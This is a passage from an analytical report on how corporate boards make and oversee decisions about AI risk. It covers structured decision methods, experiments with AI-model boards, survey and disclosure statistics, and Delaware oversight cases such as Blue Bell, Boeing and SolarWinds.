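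Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the method more directly in 2010. As Collins describes it, 178 university students each used one of five procedures to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. Their confidence also rose the most after they thought of solutions.

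Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident. The students' plan never went into effect, so nobody could tell whether the more doubtful students had judged it more accurately. A premortem is therefore an easy way to find objections, but a board still has to check them.

### Assigned dissent

When a board asks one director to argue against a proposal, it is trying to imitate real disagreement, which does help. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose the best of four job candidates. When all three members first favoured the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever chose the right one. Groups whose members first disagreed did better, even if every member was wrong at the start.

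Staged disagreement also helps. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) found that groups of managers who had to argue about a business problem made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. This is one of the few experiments with subjects who resemble directors. In a later hidden-profile experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. The groups with an advocate also had more personal conflict, which may matter more on a board that works together for years than in a group that meets once.

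A sincere objector seems more useful than an appointed devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that groups came up with more and better solutions when they faced someone who really disagreed. People can discount an argument if they know the speaker is playing a role. A chair who has collected written doubts could therefore ask the director with the most serious ones to lead the challenge, and appoint a devil's advocate only if nobody has any.

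Some boards and executives now give the role of dissenter to AI. Birchall reports that one chief executive has a model play an activist investor, a shareholder who campaigns for changes at the company. Nemeth's results strengthen the worry that directors will find a model easy to ignore, because they know it has no stake in being right. A model might make up for that by finding better objections than a director would. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving some groups a human dissenter and others an AI one.

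### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to the experts who do best on a test, whereas boards usually favour those with the best reputations. The organiser first asks each expert some questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate, a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low. About 90% of the true answers should fall between the expert's low and high values.

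Experts score well if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative. The organiser uses the scores to weight the experts' answers to the questions that matter, and an expert who scores badly enough may receive no weight.

In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies that used Cooke's method. They weighted experts by their accuracy on some of the test questions, then tested those weights on the rest. The weights did better overall than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies because they gave much narrower ranges. Equal weighting was somewhat better at producing ranges that contained the true value, so a board mainly worried about bad surprises has less reason to prefer Cooke's weights. Cooke was also assessing his own method, although he and Colson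 used real studies of risk, not classroom exercises.

The method probably suits a board's advisers better than the board itself. A frontier developer could test outside security experts on past incidents before asking them how likely someone is to steal its next model. It is hard to find test questions close enough to the real one. An expert who is very accurate about credit card theft may know little about how a foreign government would attack an AI developer.

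### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony combined several of these ideas in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Their Mediating Assessments Protocol splits a large decision into smaller judgments and delays the overall verdict until people have made all of them. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give a fuller version in the book *Noise* (2021), with six steps. For the insurer's claims software, it would go like this:

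1. The directors choose the assessments on which the decision depends. They might settle on accuracy, fairness between groups of customers, the supplier's reliability, legal exposure, and how easily the insurer could go back to human handlers.
2. Analysts rate the software on each assessment by comparing it with similar cases. "More accurate than three-quarters of comparable systems" tells directors more than "good".
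3. Different analysts work on different assessments, as far as possible without consulting one another, so that an impressive accuracy score does not make the supplier look more reliable.
4. At the meeting, the chair takes the assessments one at a time, and the directors do not yet discuss whether to approve.
5. For each assessment, every director writes down a rating. The chair shows everyone the spread, the directors discuss their differences, and then they rate it again.
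6. The directors look at all the ratings together and decide. They may use their intuition at this point, and no formula binds them.

The last step, an intuitive overall judgment, surprises people because Kahneman is known for his work on errors of intuition. It goes back to the 1950s, when he redesigned interviews for the Israeli army. Interviewers had been forming general impressions that predicted recruits' performance very poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, then close their eyes and give an overall rating. By his account in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the new scores predicted performance much better, and the final intuitive rating did as well as the six scores combined.

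Research on interviews supports choosing the assessments in advance and scoring them separately, and hidden-profile research gives some reason to leave the verdict until the end. But these studies test only parts of the protocol. No published experiment appears to have compared boards or executive teams that used the whole protocol with others that decided in their usual way.

Directors who make five separate assessments can miss a danger that arises only in combination, such as software that treats some customers unfairly and a supplier that is too slow to correct it. Boivie and colleagues' objection that directors already have too much to process also applies here, so it seems sensible to keep the protocol for a few large decisions. The protocol's inventors have good evidence for its components but much less for combining them in this way.

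### Five estimates of one risk

Suppose a board is considering an AI system that would be worth $12 million a year to the company. A serious failure would cost $200 million. Five directors separately estimate the chance of such a failure in any one year at 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 25%.

If the chair takes the median (the middle estimate), which is 4%, the expected loss is 4% of $200 million, or $8 million a year. That is less than the benefit, so the board approves. If the chair takes the mean, which is 8.4%, the expected loss is $16.8 million a year, and the board refuses.

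Whether the board approves or refuses depends only on which average it takes of the same five estimates. Almost all of the difference comes from the director who estimated 25%. Without that estimate, the mean would be 4.25% and the expected loss $8.5 million. The median is largely unaffected by how far that estimate is from the others, which protects the board from a wild guess but could also discard its best information. The mean takes that distance fully into account, so it keeps the information but exposes the board to a wild guess.

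Before choosing an average, the board should ask the director who estimated 25% for the reasons behind that figure. The decision depends on whether the chance of failure is above 6%, the point at which the expected loss equals the benefit, and the answer might move everyone to the same side of that threshold. The director may have been counting minor outages that would cost far less than $200 million, and may lower the estimate to 5%. Or the director may know of two serious failures at other companies that use the same system, which could lead the rest of the board to raise its estimates.

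| | Estimates | Median and expected loss | Mean and expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 1, 2, 4, 10, 25% | 4%, $8 million | 8.4%, $16.8 million | Depends on the average |
| The director had misread the question | 1, 2, 4, 5, 10% | 4%, $8 million | 4.4%, $8.8 million | Approve |
| The director knew of two failures | 8, 8, 10, 15, 25% | 10%, $20 million | 13.2%, $26.4 million | Refuse |

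Directors will sometimes still disagree after talking, so the board should decide which average to use before anyone gives a number. Otherwise the chair, or whoever prepares the summary, can pick the average that produces the answer they want.

The arithmetic is also incomplete. If a loss of $200 million would bankrupt the company, the directors might reasonably refuse even at 4%. If the $200 million covers only the company's own losses, the calculation excludes harm to anyone else.

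### Boards made of language models

If human groups pool information badly, a board of AI models might do better. In 2025, researchers at INSEAD, a business school in France, and the Wharton School in Philadelphia compared AI and human boards. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025) reports the results in *Harvard Business Review*.

Stern (2026) interviewed the two lead researchers and describes the experiment's design in *Aye, robot*. Six boards of human executives and one of AI chatbots received the same agenda and debated the same business issue for two hours. Human experts and AI assessors then rated each board on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts, how fully everyone took part, and the chair's performance.

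The AI board did better on almost everything. Assessors said that the humans kept discussing the options without settling on a strategy, and made little use of the papers they received beforehand. The AI board quoted figures from the documents, dealt with discrepancies between them, and set out next steps. It was weak on what assessors called the informal and interpersonal side of governance.

This result doesn't show that AI boards make better decisions, because the assessors rated the discussion and its output, and no company carried out any of the decisions. Clear, well-organised text that cites its sources scores well under several of the headings, and language models produce such text easily. There was also only one AI board. INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes that board as following standard board protocols and using a structured memory system, so some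 of its advantage may have come from structure. Human boards with an equally strict procedure would have made a fairer comparison.

Other researchers have isolated one factor at a time. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) simulates AI boards that vote on 154 proposals. Every board receives the same analysis of each proposal, and the boards differ only in how much their members trust AI, so any difference in how many proposals they approve must come from the members.

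Groups of AI models can fail in the same way as human groups. Li and colleagues gave 65 hidden-profile tasks to groups built from 15 language models. The groups were right 30.1% of the time, against 80.7% for single models that had all the facts, and larger groups did worse. The models could use an unshared fact once one of them mentioned it, but they did not check whether the others had facts they lacked. A simple communication procedure improved the results substantially. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind the best available now. But how well a model solved the tasks on its own did not reliably predict how well it did in a group, so stronger models may still have the problem.

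The INSEAD and Wharton boards all worked from one set of papers, so that experiment mainly tested how well a group uses information it already shares. Real directors also bring knowledge that nobody has written down. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on how AI models reason together, adds that more agents or longer discussion can amplify errors the agents have in common. Five copies of one model probably share more errors than five directors with different careers do.

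Tests against outcomes are more informative than ratings of a discussion, but their results are mixed. According to NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*, leading models were significantly better than experienced people at forecasting which new ventures would succeed, in a contest held before anyone knew the results. But in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), two senior finance professionals ran a simulated company and scored $152.2 million, while the best AI agent scored $78.8 million. Both professionals kept the company alive in every run, and the agent did so in 80%. That agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, so the gap is weak evidence of what the strongest models could do today. The tasks also differ, because running a company takes many decisions that depend on one another, while forecasting a venture takes a single judgment.

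The lead researchers do not propose replacing directors. Yakubovich told Stern that he could not foresee when anyone would be sure that AI would act without major mistakes. Shekshnia suggests, among other uses, an AI coach that tells the chair when someone has not spoken or when the group has passed over a good point. The coach is aimed at the hidden-profile problem and seems more promising than giving a model a vote. But it has to listen to the meeting, and Megan Pantelides of Board Intelligence warned Stern that a recording of everything directors say could be used in a lawsuit against them. Directors who fear that may again keep their doubts to themselves.

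### Few directors, and little feedback

Hardly any of these experiments studied real boards. Veinott and colleagues used students, and Peabody's *Improving Planning* (2017) tested premortems on 52 army cadets planning short field exercises. Directors may benefit from having more experience than students. But they may be less willing than strangers who will never meet again to say something awkward, because they have reputations to protect and the chief executive is in the room.

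The tasks also differ. A hidden-profile group has a right answer to find, and all its members want to find it. On a board, the person with the crucial fact may be an executive who would prefer to keep it private, and asking everyone to share what they know works much less well in that case.

A harder problem is that directors get little chance to learn whether they judge AI risk well. In the example of the five directors, if the true chance of failure is 4% a year, the company has a 66% chance of going ten years without a failure. If it is 8.4%, the chance is still 42%. Ten years without a failure would therefore do little to show which average was right, though most directors would probably take it as proof that they had been right to approve. It would not completely rule out even the one director's estimate of 25%, since about one in eighteen companies with that level of risk would also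 go ten years without a failure.

The insurer can check a sample of its software's decisions every month. A frontier developer's directors get less feedback on the risks that matter most, but they could practise on more frequent events by forecasting the results of safety tests before staff run them, or how soon outsiders will get around a new safeguard. After a year or two they would know whose estimates to trust on those questions. It is much less certain that the same people would also judge catastrophes well.

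Boards can also learn from old decisions if they recorded what they expected. The review that IoD NZ describes went back over a decade and found that when the board had chosen to defer a decision or run a pilot first, it had been right only two times in ten. Revenue forecasts had run 12% too high on average, and some market assumptions that board papers still presented as current were nine years old. Hutcheson said that none of this work needed artificial intelligence. Hindsight may have biased the verdict on the deferrals and pilots, since someone had to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The forecasts are easier to check because the board could compare the original numbers with the results.

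## What surveys and company disclosures show boards doing

The two large sources of evidence, surveys and company filings, both suggest that AI has moved quickly onto board agendas since 2023 and that practical controls have lagged behind. Surveys reach real directors, which most experiments do not, but the directors are describing their own conduct, and nearly all the surveys come from organisations that sell boards advice, training or software. In company filings, management and its lawyers choose the words.

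### Time on the agenda

NACD, the American directors' association, surveys directors every year. In its *AI and Board Governance* (2023), 95% of directors expected AI to affect their business within a year, but only 28% said their boards regularly discussed it. In its *Survey Analysis* (2025), more than 62% said they set aside agenda time for the full board to discuss AI.

The real increase is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The 2025 survey asked 211 people, "Which of the following activities relating to AI oversight has your board performed?" and let them tick every answer that applied. A board that had held only one session on AI could tick the box for agenda time, even if it didn't discuss AI regularly. Even with a random sample, the 62% could be off by six or seven points either way. The sample probably wasn't random, because directors who fill in a professional body's questionnaire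 are likely to be more diligent than average.

Sandlin and colleagues report that, in answer to the same question, 23% of boards said they had assessed how AI might disrupt the company, 21% had audited where the company used AI, and about 11% had approved an annual AI budget. About three times as many boards had made time to discuss AI as had audited its use.

NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026) covers 192 respondents, 92% of them independent directors. It reports that fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI and related changes in the workforce would affect the company's plans for hiring and developing staff.

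Surveys of how often boards discuss AI give lower figures than NACD's 62%. In January and February 2025, the accounting firm Deloitte surveyed 695 people around the world. 17% said AI was on their board's agenda at every meeting, and 31% said it was not yet on the agenda at all, according to Deloitte's *Governance of AI*. At the end of that year, the consulting firm Protiviti and BoardProspects, a directors' network, surveyed 772 directors and executives. 26% said their boards discussed AI at every meeting, according to Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*. Boards may have become more attentive to AI during 2025, or the two surveys may have reached different people.

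The accounting firm PwC asked 594 directors of US public companies to choose up to three skills that their board needed to strengthen. According to PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% chose AI, more than twice the share for any other skill. But only 27% rated specialised expertise as very important in choosing the next director, compared with 81% for fitting the board's culture and ways of working. A board that recruits mainly for fit may end up with few directors who raise objections, even though a director can fit in and still object.

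PwC also reports that 81% of directors think their board could challenge management more effectively on strategy. The survey asked, "How can your board more effectively challenge management on corporate strategy?" This wording assumes room for improvement, which probably raises the figure.

Most boards learn about AI from the managers they supervise. In March and April 2026, Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, surveyed company secretaries, lawyers and other governance staff. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports that, of the 69 public companies that answered a question about directors' education, 77% had held management briefings or education sessions on AI in the previous six months. Only 26% had brought in outside experts. Management briefings are cheap and specific to the company, but directors are unlikely to learn from them which questions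 management would rather avoid.

### Directors' own use of AI

Surveys differ widely on how many directors use AI for board work. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) gives a much lower figure than *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, which reports on a survey by the magazine Corporate Board Member and the board software company Diligent. The highest figure comes from OnBoard (2026), another board software company.

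| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI | Policy on that use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | About 600 directors of US public companies, 2026 | 40% use AI in their oversight role, up from 35% in 2025 | No figure |
| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies, June 2026 | 82% used generative AI for board work in the past six months | 54% have no guidance; 6% have a formal policy for the board |
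| OnBoard | 531 governance professionals, including directors, to 1 June 2026 | 92% of directors use AI for board work | 63% of boards have no formal policy; 6% have an enforced one |
| Deloitte | Mostly secretaries and lawyers at 92 US public companies, March–April 2026 | 71% don't know whether directors use it for meetings | 51% have no policy or guidance specific to the board |

The wording explains some of the gap. A director who asked a chatbot one question before a recent meeting has used AI for board work in the past six months, but might not say she uses AI in her oversight role. The samples probably matter too, because people who answer a software company's questionnaire are likely to be keener on software than most directors.

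About 30% of the directors in the Corporate Board Member survey had used generative AI to summarise board papers. This narrower figure is more useful than the 82%, because a director who relies on a summary may never see what it left out. An Australian court has already objected to directors using AI this way privately, without an agreed policy.

Deloitte asked whether, "to your knowledge", directors had used AI for activities such as summarising papers or preparing questions. The high share of "don't know" answers matters because company secretaries usually send out the board pack and look after the minutes. If they don't know what directors do with the papers, the company can't tell whether someone has pasted a confidential takeover plan into a public chatbot. Only 8% of 72 public companies, or about six, expected directors to review AI output, validate its sources or check its accuracy.

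Board Intelligence surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Birchall reports that 49% of the directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. "Reviewing" could mean anything from one conversation to a written list of decisions that AI is not allowed to make.

### What companies disclose

American companies describe their boards mainly in the proxy statement, which they send shareholders before the annual meeting. Much of what they say there about AI is voluntary, though an SEC advisory committee wants a rule requiring disclosure. Companies have been quicker to name AI as a risk than to explain who oversees it. The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%*.

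The latest broad count of board oversight, *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), uses January 2026 data on 3,048 American companies. The data come from the governance ratings of ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, and those ratings draw on public disclosures. An earlier count by ISS's sister business, ISS-Corporate (2026), covers the S&P 500 in 2025. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026), by the rival adviser Glass Lewis, examines the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, an index of very large companies. Morrison's *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (2025) summarises a review by the accounting firm EY of proxy statements and annual reports from 80 of the Fortune 100.

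Two newer counts concern directors' expertise. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) uses a commercial database of filings to count companies that cited a director's AI experience. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) uses ISS's own classification of non-executive directors' skills.

| Count | Companies | Board oversight of AI | A committee in charge | At least one director with AI expertise |
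|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass Lewis | S&P 100, 2025 | 54% | 34% | – |
| EY, in Morrison | 80 of the Fortune 100, to July 2025 | 48% | 40% | 35% |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500, 2025 | 22% | – | – |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | 8% | – | 16% |
| Henderson and Smith | S&P 500, 2026 season | – | – | 37% |
| Morgan Stanley | S&P 500, June 2026 | – | – | 68% (non-executives only) |

EY's 48% figure for oversight comes from Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. The 34% figure for committee oversight at S&P 100 companies is derived from Glass Lewis's finding that 63% of the companies disclosing oversight gave it to a committee.

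Company size accounts for most of the range in the oversight column. If 54 companies in the S&P 100 and about 110 in the S&P 500 disclose oversight, the share among the other 400 companies in the S&P 500 is about 14%. Among the roughly 2,500 smaller companies in ISS's count, it is about 5%. These figures are rough because Glass Lewis and ISS may define oversight differently, but they suggest that the largest companies' practices are a poor guide to those of smaller companies.

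The main problem in measuring directors' AI expertise is defining it. Henderson and Smith found that companies cited AI experience for 5% of S&P 500 directors, while Morgan Stanley puts the share of non-executives with AI skills at around one in five. The Conference Board put it below 3% at the end of 2025. Directors cannot have learned enough between December and June to explain these differences. Morgan Stanley also found that 62% of the non-executives with AI skills had joined their boards by 2022, so few of them are likely to have been executives while a company was adopting today's AI. None of the counts measures what directors know. Henderson and Smith's count is probably the most useful for comparing companies over time, because it shows the same measure rising from 11% of companies in 2022 to 37% in 2026.

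*2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*, a Glass Lewis review, found that about seven in ten of Europe's largest companies report board oversight of AI (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026). More than half of large companies in continental Europe have an AI policy, up from around one in five a year earlier. In the United States, 21% of companies in the Russell 1000, an index of larger firms, have one, up from about 15%.

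Filings can understate or overstate how much a board supervises AI. If a board supervises AI carefully but doesn't mention it, ISS counts the company among the 92% with no disclosed oversight. A company can join the other 8% because a lawyer added "including artificial intelligence" to the audit committee's duties, even if the committee does nothing new. EY's figure for oversight tripled from 16% in a single year, and it seems unlikely that boards changed their behaviour as fast as companies changed their wording.

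Companies also have more reason to choose their wording carefully. Henderson and Smith report that investors want a clearer view of how boards oversee AI, and that they increasingly use AI to read filings and compare them with outside sources such as job advertisements and employee reviews. These comparisons could expose a company that claims careful oversight while its own staff complain that its AI systems aren't tested.

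### AI-literate boards and profits

Articles for directors often credit the MIT Center for Information Systems Research with finding that companies whose boards understand digital technology and AI had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the boards' understanding caused the higher returns, because the companies also differ in many other ways.

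Successful companies find it easier to recruit sought-after directors, so the profits may have come first. A good chief executive might also both run the company well and want directors who understand technology. Comparing each company with its industry removes some differences, but two insurers, one selling online and the other relying on local agents, may still differ in profits, technology and directors for reasons unrelated to the board.

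A company can also easily raise its return on equity, which is a year's profit divided by the shareholders' capital, without running the business any better or its directors learning anything about AI. Suppose a company earns $15 million on $100 million of equity, a return of 15%. It then borrows $50 million at 5% interest to buy back its own shares. Interest of $2.5 million a year reduces its profit to $12.5 million, but its equity falls to $50 million. Ignoring tax, the return rises to 25%.

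PwC's research has the same difficulty. It looked at S&P 500 companies from 2022 to 2025, excluding AI builders such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies that invested more than 0.5% of revenue in AI beat the typical shareholder return in their sector by 21%, while those that invested less fell 2% short. PwC offers this to boards as a benchmark, though it warns them that the message is not simply to spend more. But the comparison covers spending, not what directors know or do, and a company with growing sales can more easily afford to experiment.

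In the press release for the Protiviti survey, Samantha Foley of BoardProspects says that directors who treat AI as a standing priority "create the conditions for better governance and sustainable value creation". This is plausible, but Protiviti and BoardProspects surveyed people in a single quarter, so their data can't show whether the discussions or the results came first. The results could have led to the discussions, since a company with a promising AI product has more to discuss at every meeting.

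Researchers could better estimate the board's effect by tracking companies before and after an AI-literate director joins and comparing them with similar companies that didn't appoint one. Unexpected departures, such as deaths, would provide an even better test because companies don't choose their timing, as they do with appointments. If results fell after these directors died but not at similar companies, the directors had probably contributed to those results.

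Such a study would still provide little evidence about safety. The insurer's claims software raises profits every time it refuses a valid claim and the customer gives up. The insurer's return on equity would look best in the years before anyone noticed these refusals. At a frontier AI developer, skipping a safety test saves money and brings revenue forward, and a few years without a disaster would not show that the test was unnecessary. Regulators should therefore not use these studies to decide which boards are careful, though investors could reasonably use them to choose shares.

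### Whether the discussion changed a decision

A survey question about agenda time cannot distinguish a board that spends an hour on AI and approves everything from one that spends it sending a proposal back. Directors may not be able to make that distinction reliably either, because people tend to remember asking harder questions than they did.

Executives' ratings are one check on directors' opinion of themselves, though a biased one. In PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026), 41% of 523 executives rated their board's overall effectiveness as excellent or good. An executive might give a low rating because the board is useless, or because it is being difficult in ways its job may require.

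One recent survey does cover what companies did after AI incidents. In September 2026, IBM surveyed 3,221 executives at companies with at least 1,000 employees in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. According to a Korean news report, *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026), 80% of them had seen an AI incident, such as a data leak or a malfunctioning AI agent, reach the board or top executives in the past year. Of the companies that had incidents, only 40% changed their AI policies or controls.

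Some of the others may have had minor incidents that existing controls handled well. The answers about responsibility are harder to explain away. Although 98% of respondents said their company had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, they disagreed about who would answer for harm caused by an AI agent. The most common choice, the head of information or technology, got 17%. If AI adoption outpaced the company's controls, 56% said they would carry on within set risk limits, while 33% would wait until the controls were ready. These answers are self-reported by executives, and IBM sells AI and tools for governing it.

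Comparing what management proposed with what the board approved would give better evidence. Suppose the insurer's board received ten AI proposals last year and a researcher had access to the papers. If management proposed a 3% limit on wrongful refusals by the claims software, and the board approved a 2% limit with a monthly check of refused claims, the board's discussion changed the proposal. The discussions may have had no effect if the board approved all ten proposals word for word.

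Refusals are the clearest sign that a board scrutinizes proposals, but their number is hard to interpret. A board that never refuses anything might be inattentive, or it might be so demanding that management drops weak proposals before the meeting. To tell which, a researcher would need earlier drafts of the proposals and interviews with the staff who wrote them. A board could also refuse a few trivial projects each year to look independent.

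Delayed launches are easier to see from outside, though companies delay products for many reasons. To credit the board for a delay, an investigator would need records from the time showing the original launch date, the test result or objection that worried directors, the condition they set, and that the company met this condition before launching. If the delay ended when a rival released its product and the condition was still unmet, that would count against the board.

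Minutes can supply much of this if they record reasons and objections. Many will not, because company lawyers often prefer short minutes that give a future plaintiff little to quote. Minutes also reflect what someone chose to write down after the decision, so drafts, emails and directors' written views from before the meeting are a useful check. Outsiders usually see such material only when a regulator demands it or a shareholder sues.

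Companies could publish some of this without revealing secrets. For example, they could add one line to the proxy statement each year, giving the number of AI proposals the board approved unchanged, altered, postponed or refused. Surveys could also ask directors to describe the last change their board made to an AI proposal. Even if a director couldn't think of one, that answer would be more informative than a tick beside "agenda time".

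## How courts have assessed boards that missed serious risks

When shareholders sue a board, judges often publicly describe what the directors knew and what they did about it. But most of these cases end before anyone testifies.

In Delaware, lawsuits over risks a board missed can end early because shareholders suing on the company's behalf must usually show that the board cannot decide impartially whether to sue, for example because at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The judge assumes at this stage that the shareholders' specific allegations are true. The case is normally over if the shareholders lose, but if they win, they have shown only that their allegations, if true, would amount to bad faith, and the directors can still dispute them at trial.

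### Blue Bell's missing reports

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream. In 2015, listeria bacteria contaminated its products, and three customers died. The company recalled everything it sold, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff.

According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received many warnings. Inspectors had criticised conditions in the plants for years, and tests had been finding listeria since 2013. Almost none of this reached the directors, who heard about some favourable inspections but not the bad results. The minutes the shareholder cited did not suggest that the board had ever discussed food safety (Hunton Andrews Kurth, 2019).

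The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, dismissed the case. It thought the shareholder was complaining about how well Blue Bell's controls worked, not whether they existed, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). The state's Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, so a judge could infer that the directors had "made no effort" to monitor the safety of the company's only product.

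Blue Bell argued that it had complied with federal food rules and that managers regularly reported to the board on operations. Gibson Dunn (2019) explains that neither point was enough, because neither showed that the board itself had a system for monitoring food safety.

*Marchand* requires less of boards than its reputation suggests, because it leaves directors great discretion over how to design their oversight system. Blue Bell's problem was that its board appeared to have no such system. An insurer's directors could probably meet the standard by making a committee responsible for automated claims decisions and reading a report on them every quarter. Monthly tests by the company's engineers would not be enough if nobody ever told the board the results.

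### The first oversight trials

Two Delaware trials have each been called "first". In July 2025, shareholders of Meta, Facebook's parent company, went to trial against Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders. They alleged that the directors had let Facebook break a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission to protect users' privacy, and they wanted the company repaid about $8 billion in fines and other costs. The two sides settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified, so the court did not have to decide whether the directors had acted in bad faith. The settlement was for $190 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

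Meta's was the first major oversight trial to begin, and Blue Bell's, which opened on 24 February 2026, was the first to run to completion. Blue Bell's case had taken so long partly because the company formed a special committee to investigate the outbreak. The committee first decided that the company should pursue the claims itself, then handed them back in 2024 to the estate of the shareholder who had originally sued. The company had thus, unusually, sided with the people suing its leaders. Paul Kruse, the chief executive at the time of the outbreak, had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

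Kruse testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports. In Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026), he describes staff and production meetings twice a week and monthly board meetings with detailed minutes. This evidence may not help the directors much, because if detailed minutes didn't mention food safety, it is harder to believe that the board discussed it and someone forgot to write it down.

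Judge Nathan Cook focused on the US Army's complaints about sanitation at Blue Bell's plants before the outbreak. He pressed the company's leaders on what they knew about the danger, when they knew it and what they did, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns* (2026).

The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), published on 2 April, describes a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony raised doubts about whether the company had a proper reporting system. There appears to be no ruling yet. A ruling should show what evidence is enough to prove bad faith, which the 2019 decision did not have to decide because the court was assuming the allegations were true.

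### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors.

According to their complaint, the board heard much about production but very little about safety. Before the first crash, it had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. After the crash, directors saw press reports about the software, but they accepted the chief executive's assurance that the plane was safe and did not start their own investigation.

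In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the judge, Morgan Zurn, let the main claims against the directors proceed. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of oversight failure: that the directors had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash, and that they ignored red flags between the first crash and the second. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). She acknowledged that the passengers and their families were the primary victims, Fortune (2021) reports. She called the company and its stockholders "another set of victims", and they were the ones this lawsuit could compensate.

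Boeing's shareholders settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company. As part of the settlement, Boeing also created a committee for aerospace safety, agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chair and chief executive. Because the case settled, the allegations were never proved at trial. They are still a useful warning to boards about automated systems, because the directors allegedly followed how fast the company could build an aircraft but heard little about what its software might do.

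### SolarWinds and harm by criminals

SolarWinds sold software that companies and governments used to manage their networks. In 2020, it emerged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, and up to 18,000 customers had installed them. Shareholders argued that the directors had failed to oversee cybersecurity.

The board had made two committees responsible for cybersecurity. One of them received a briefing on it in February 2019, but neither raised it with the full board in the two years before the attack became public. Employees had warned managers about weak security, including an easily guessed password, but the shareholders did not show that these warnings reached the directors.

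Sam Glasscock, the judge in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), dismissed the case, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in 2023. The committees' reporting was poor but still counted as a system, and nothing suggested that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Glasscock also distinguished breaking the law from failing to stop criminals. Unless a statute or regulation requires otherwise, deciding how much to spend on preventing other people's crimes against the company is an ordinary business decision. He could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable for ignoring such a risk, but no Delaware court had held directors liable on that basis.

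Blue Bell's board may have been only slightly less attentive than SolarWinds', but it had no committee to oversee the risk, and the company was subject to detailed food safety rules.

*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, argues that *SolarWinds* leaves room for future claims about AI. It suggests that courts might treat a risk as mission-critical even where no law covers it, if the company relies heavily on the technology, the danger is widespread, and industry guidance indicates a duty to act. That reading is optimistic, because the shareholders lost *SolarWinds* even though Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was vital to a company like SolarWinds.

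### Boeing's second lawsuit

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. None of the workers on duty had experience opening or closing door plugs, and they closed this one without a quality inspection or a record of what they had removed.

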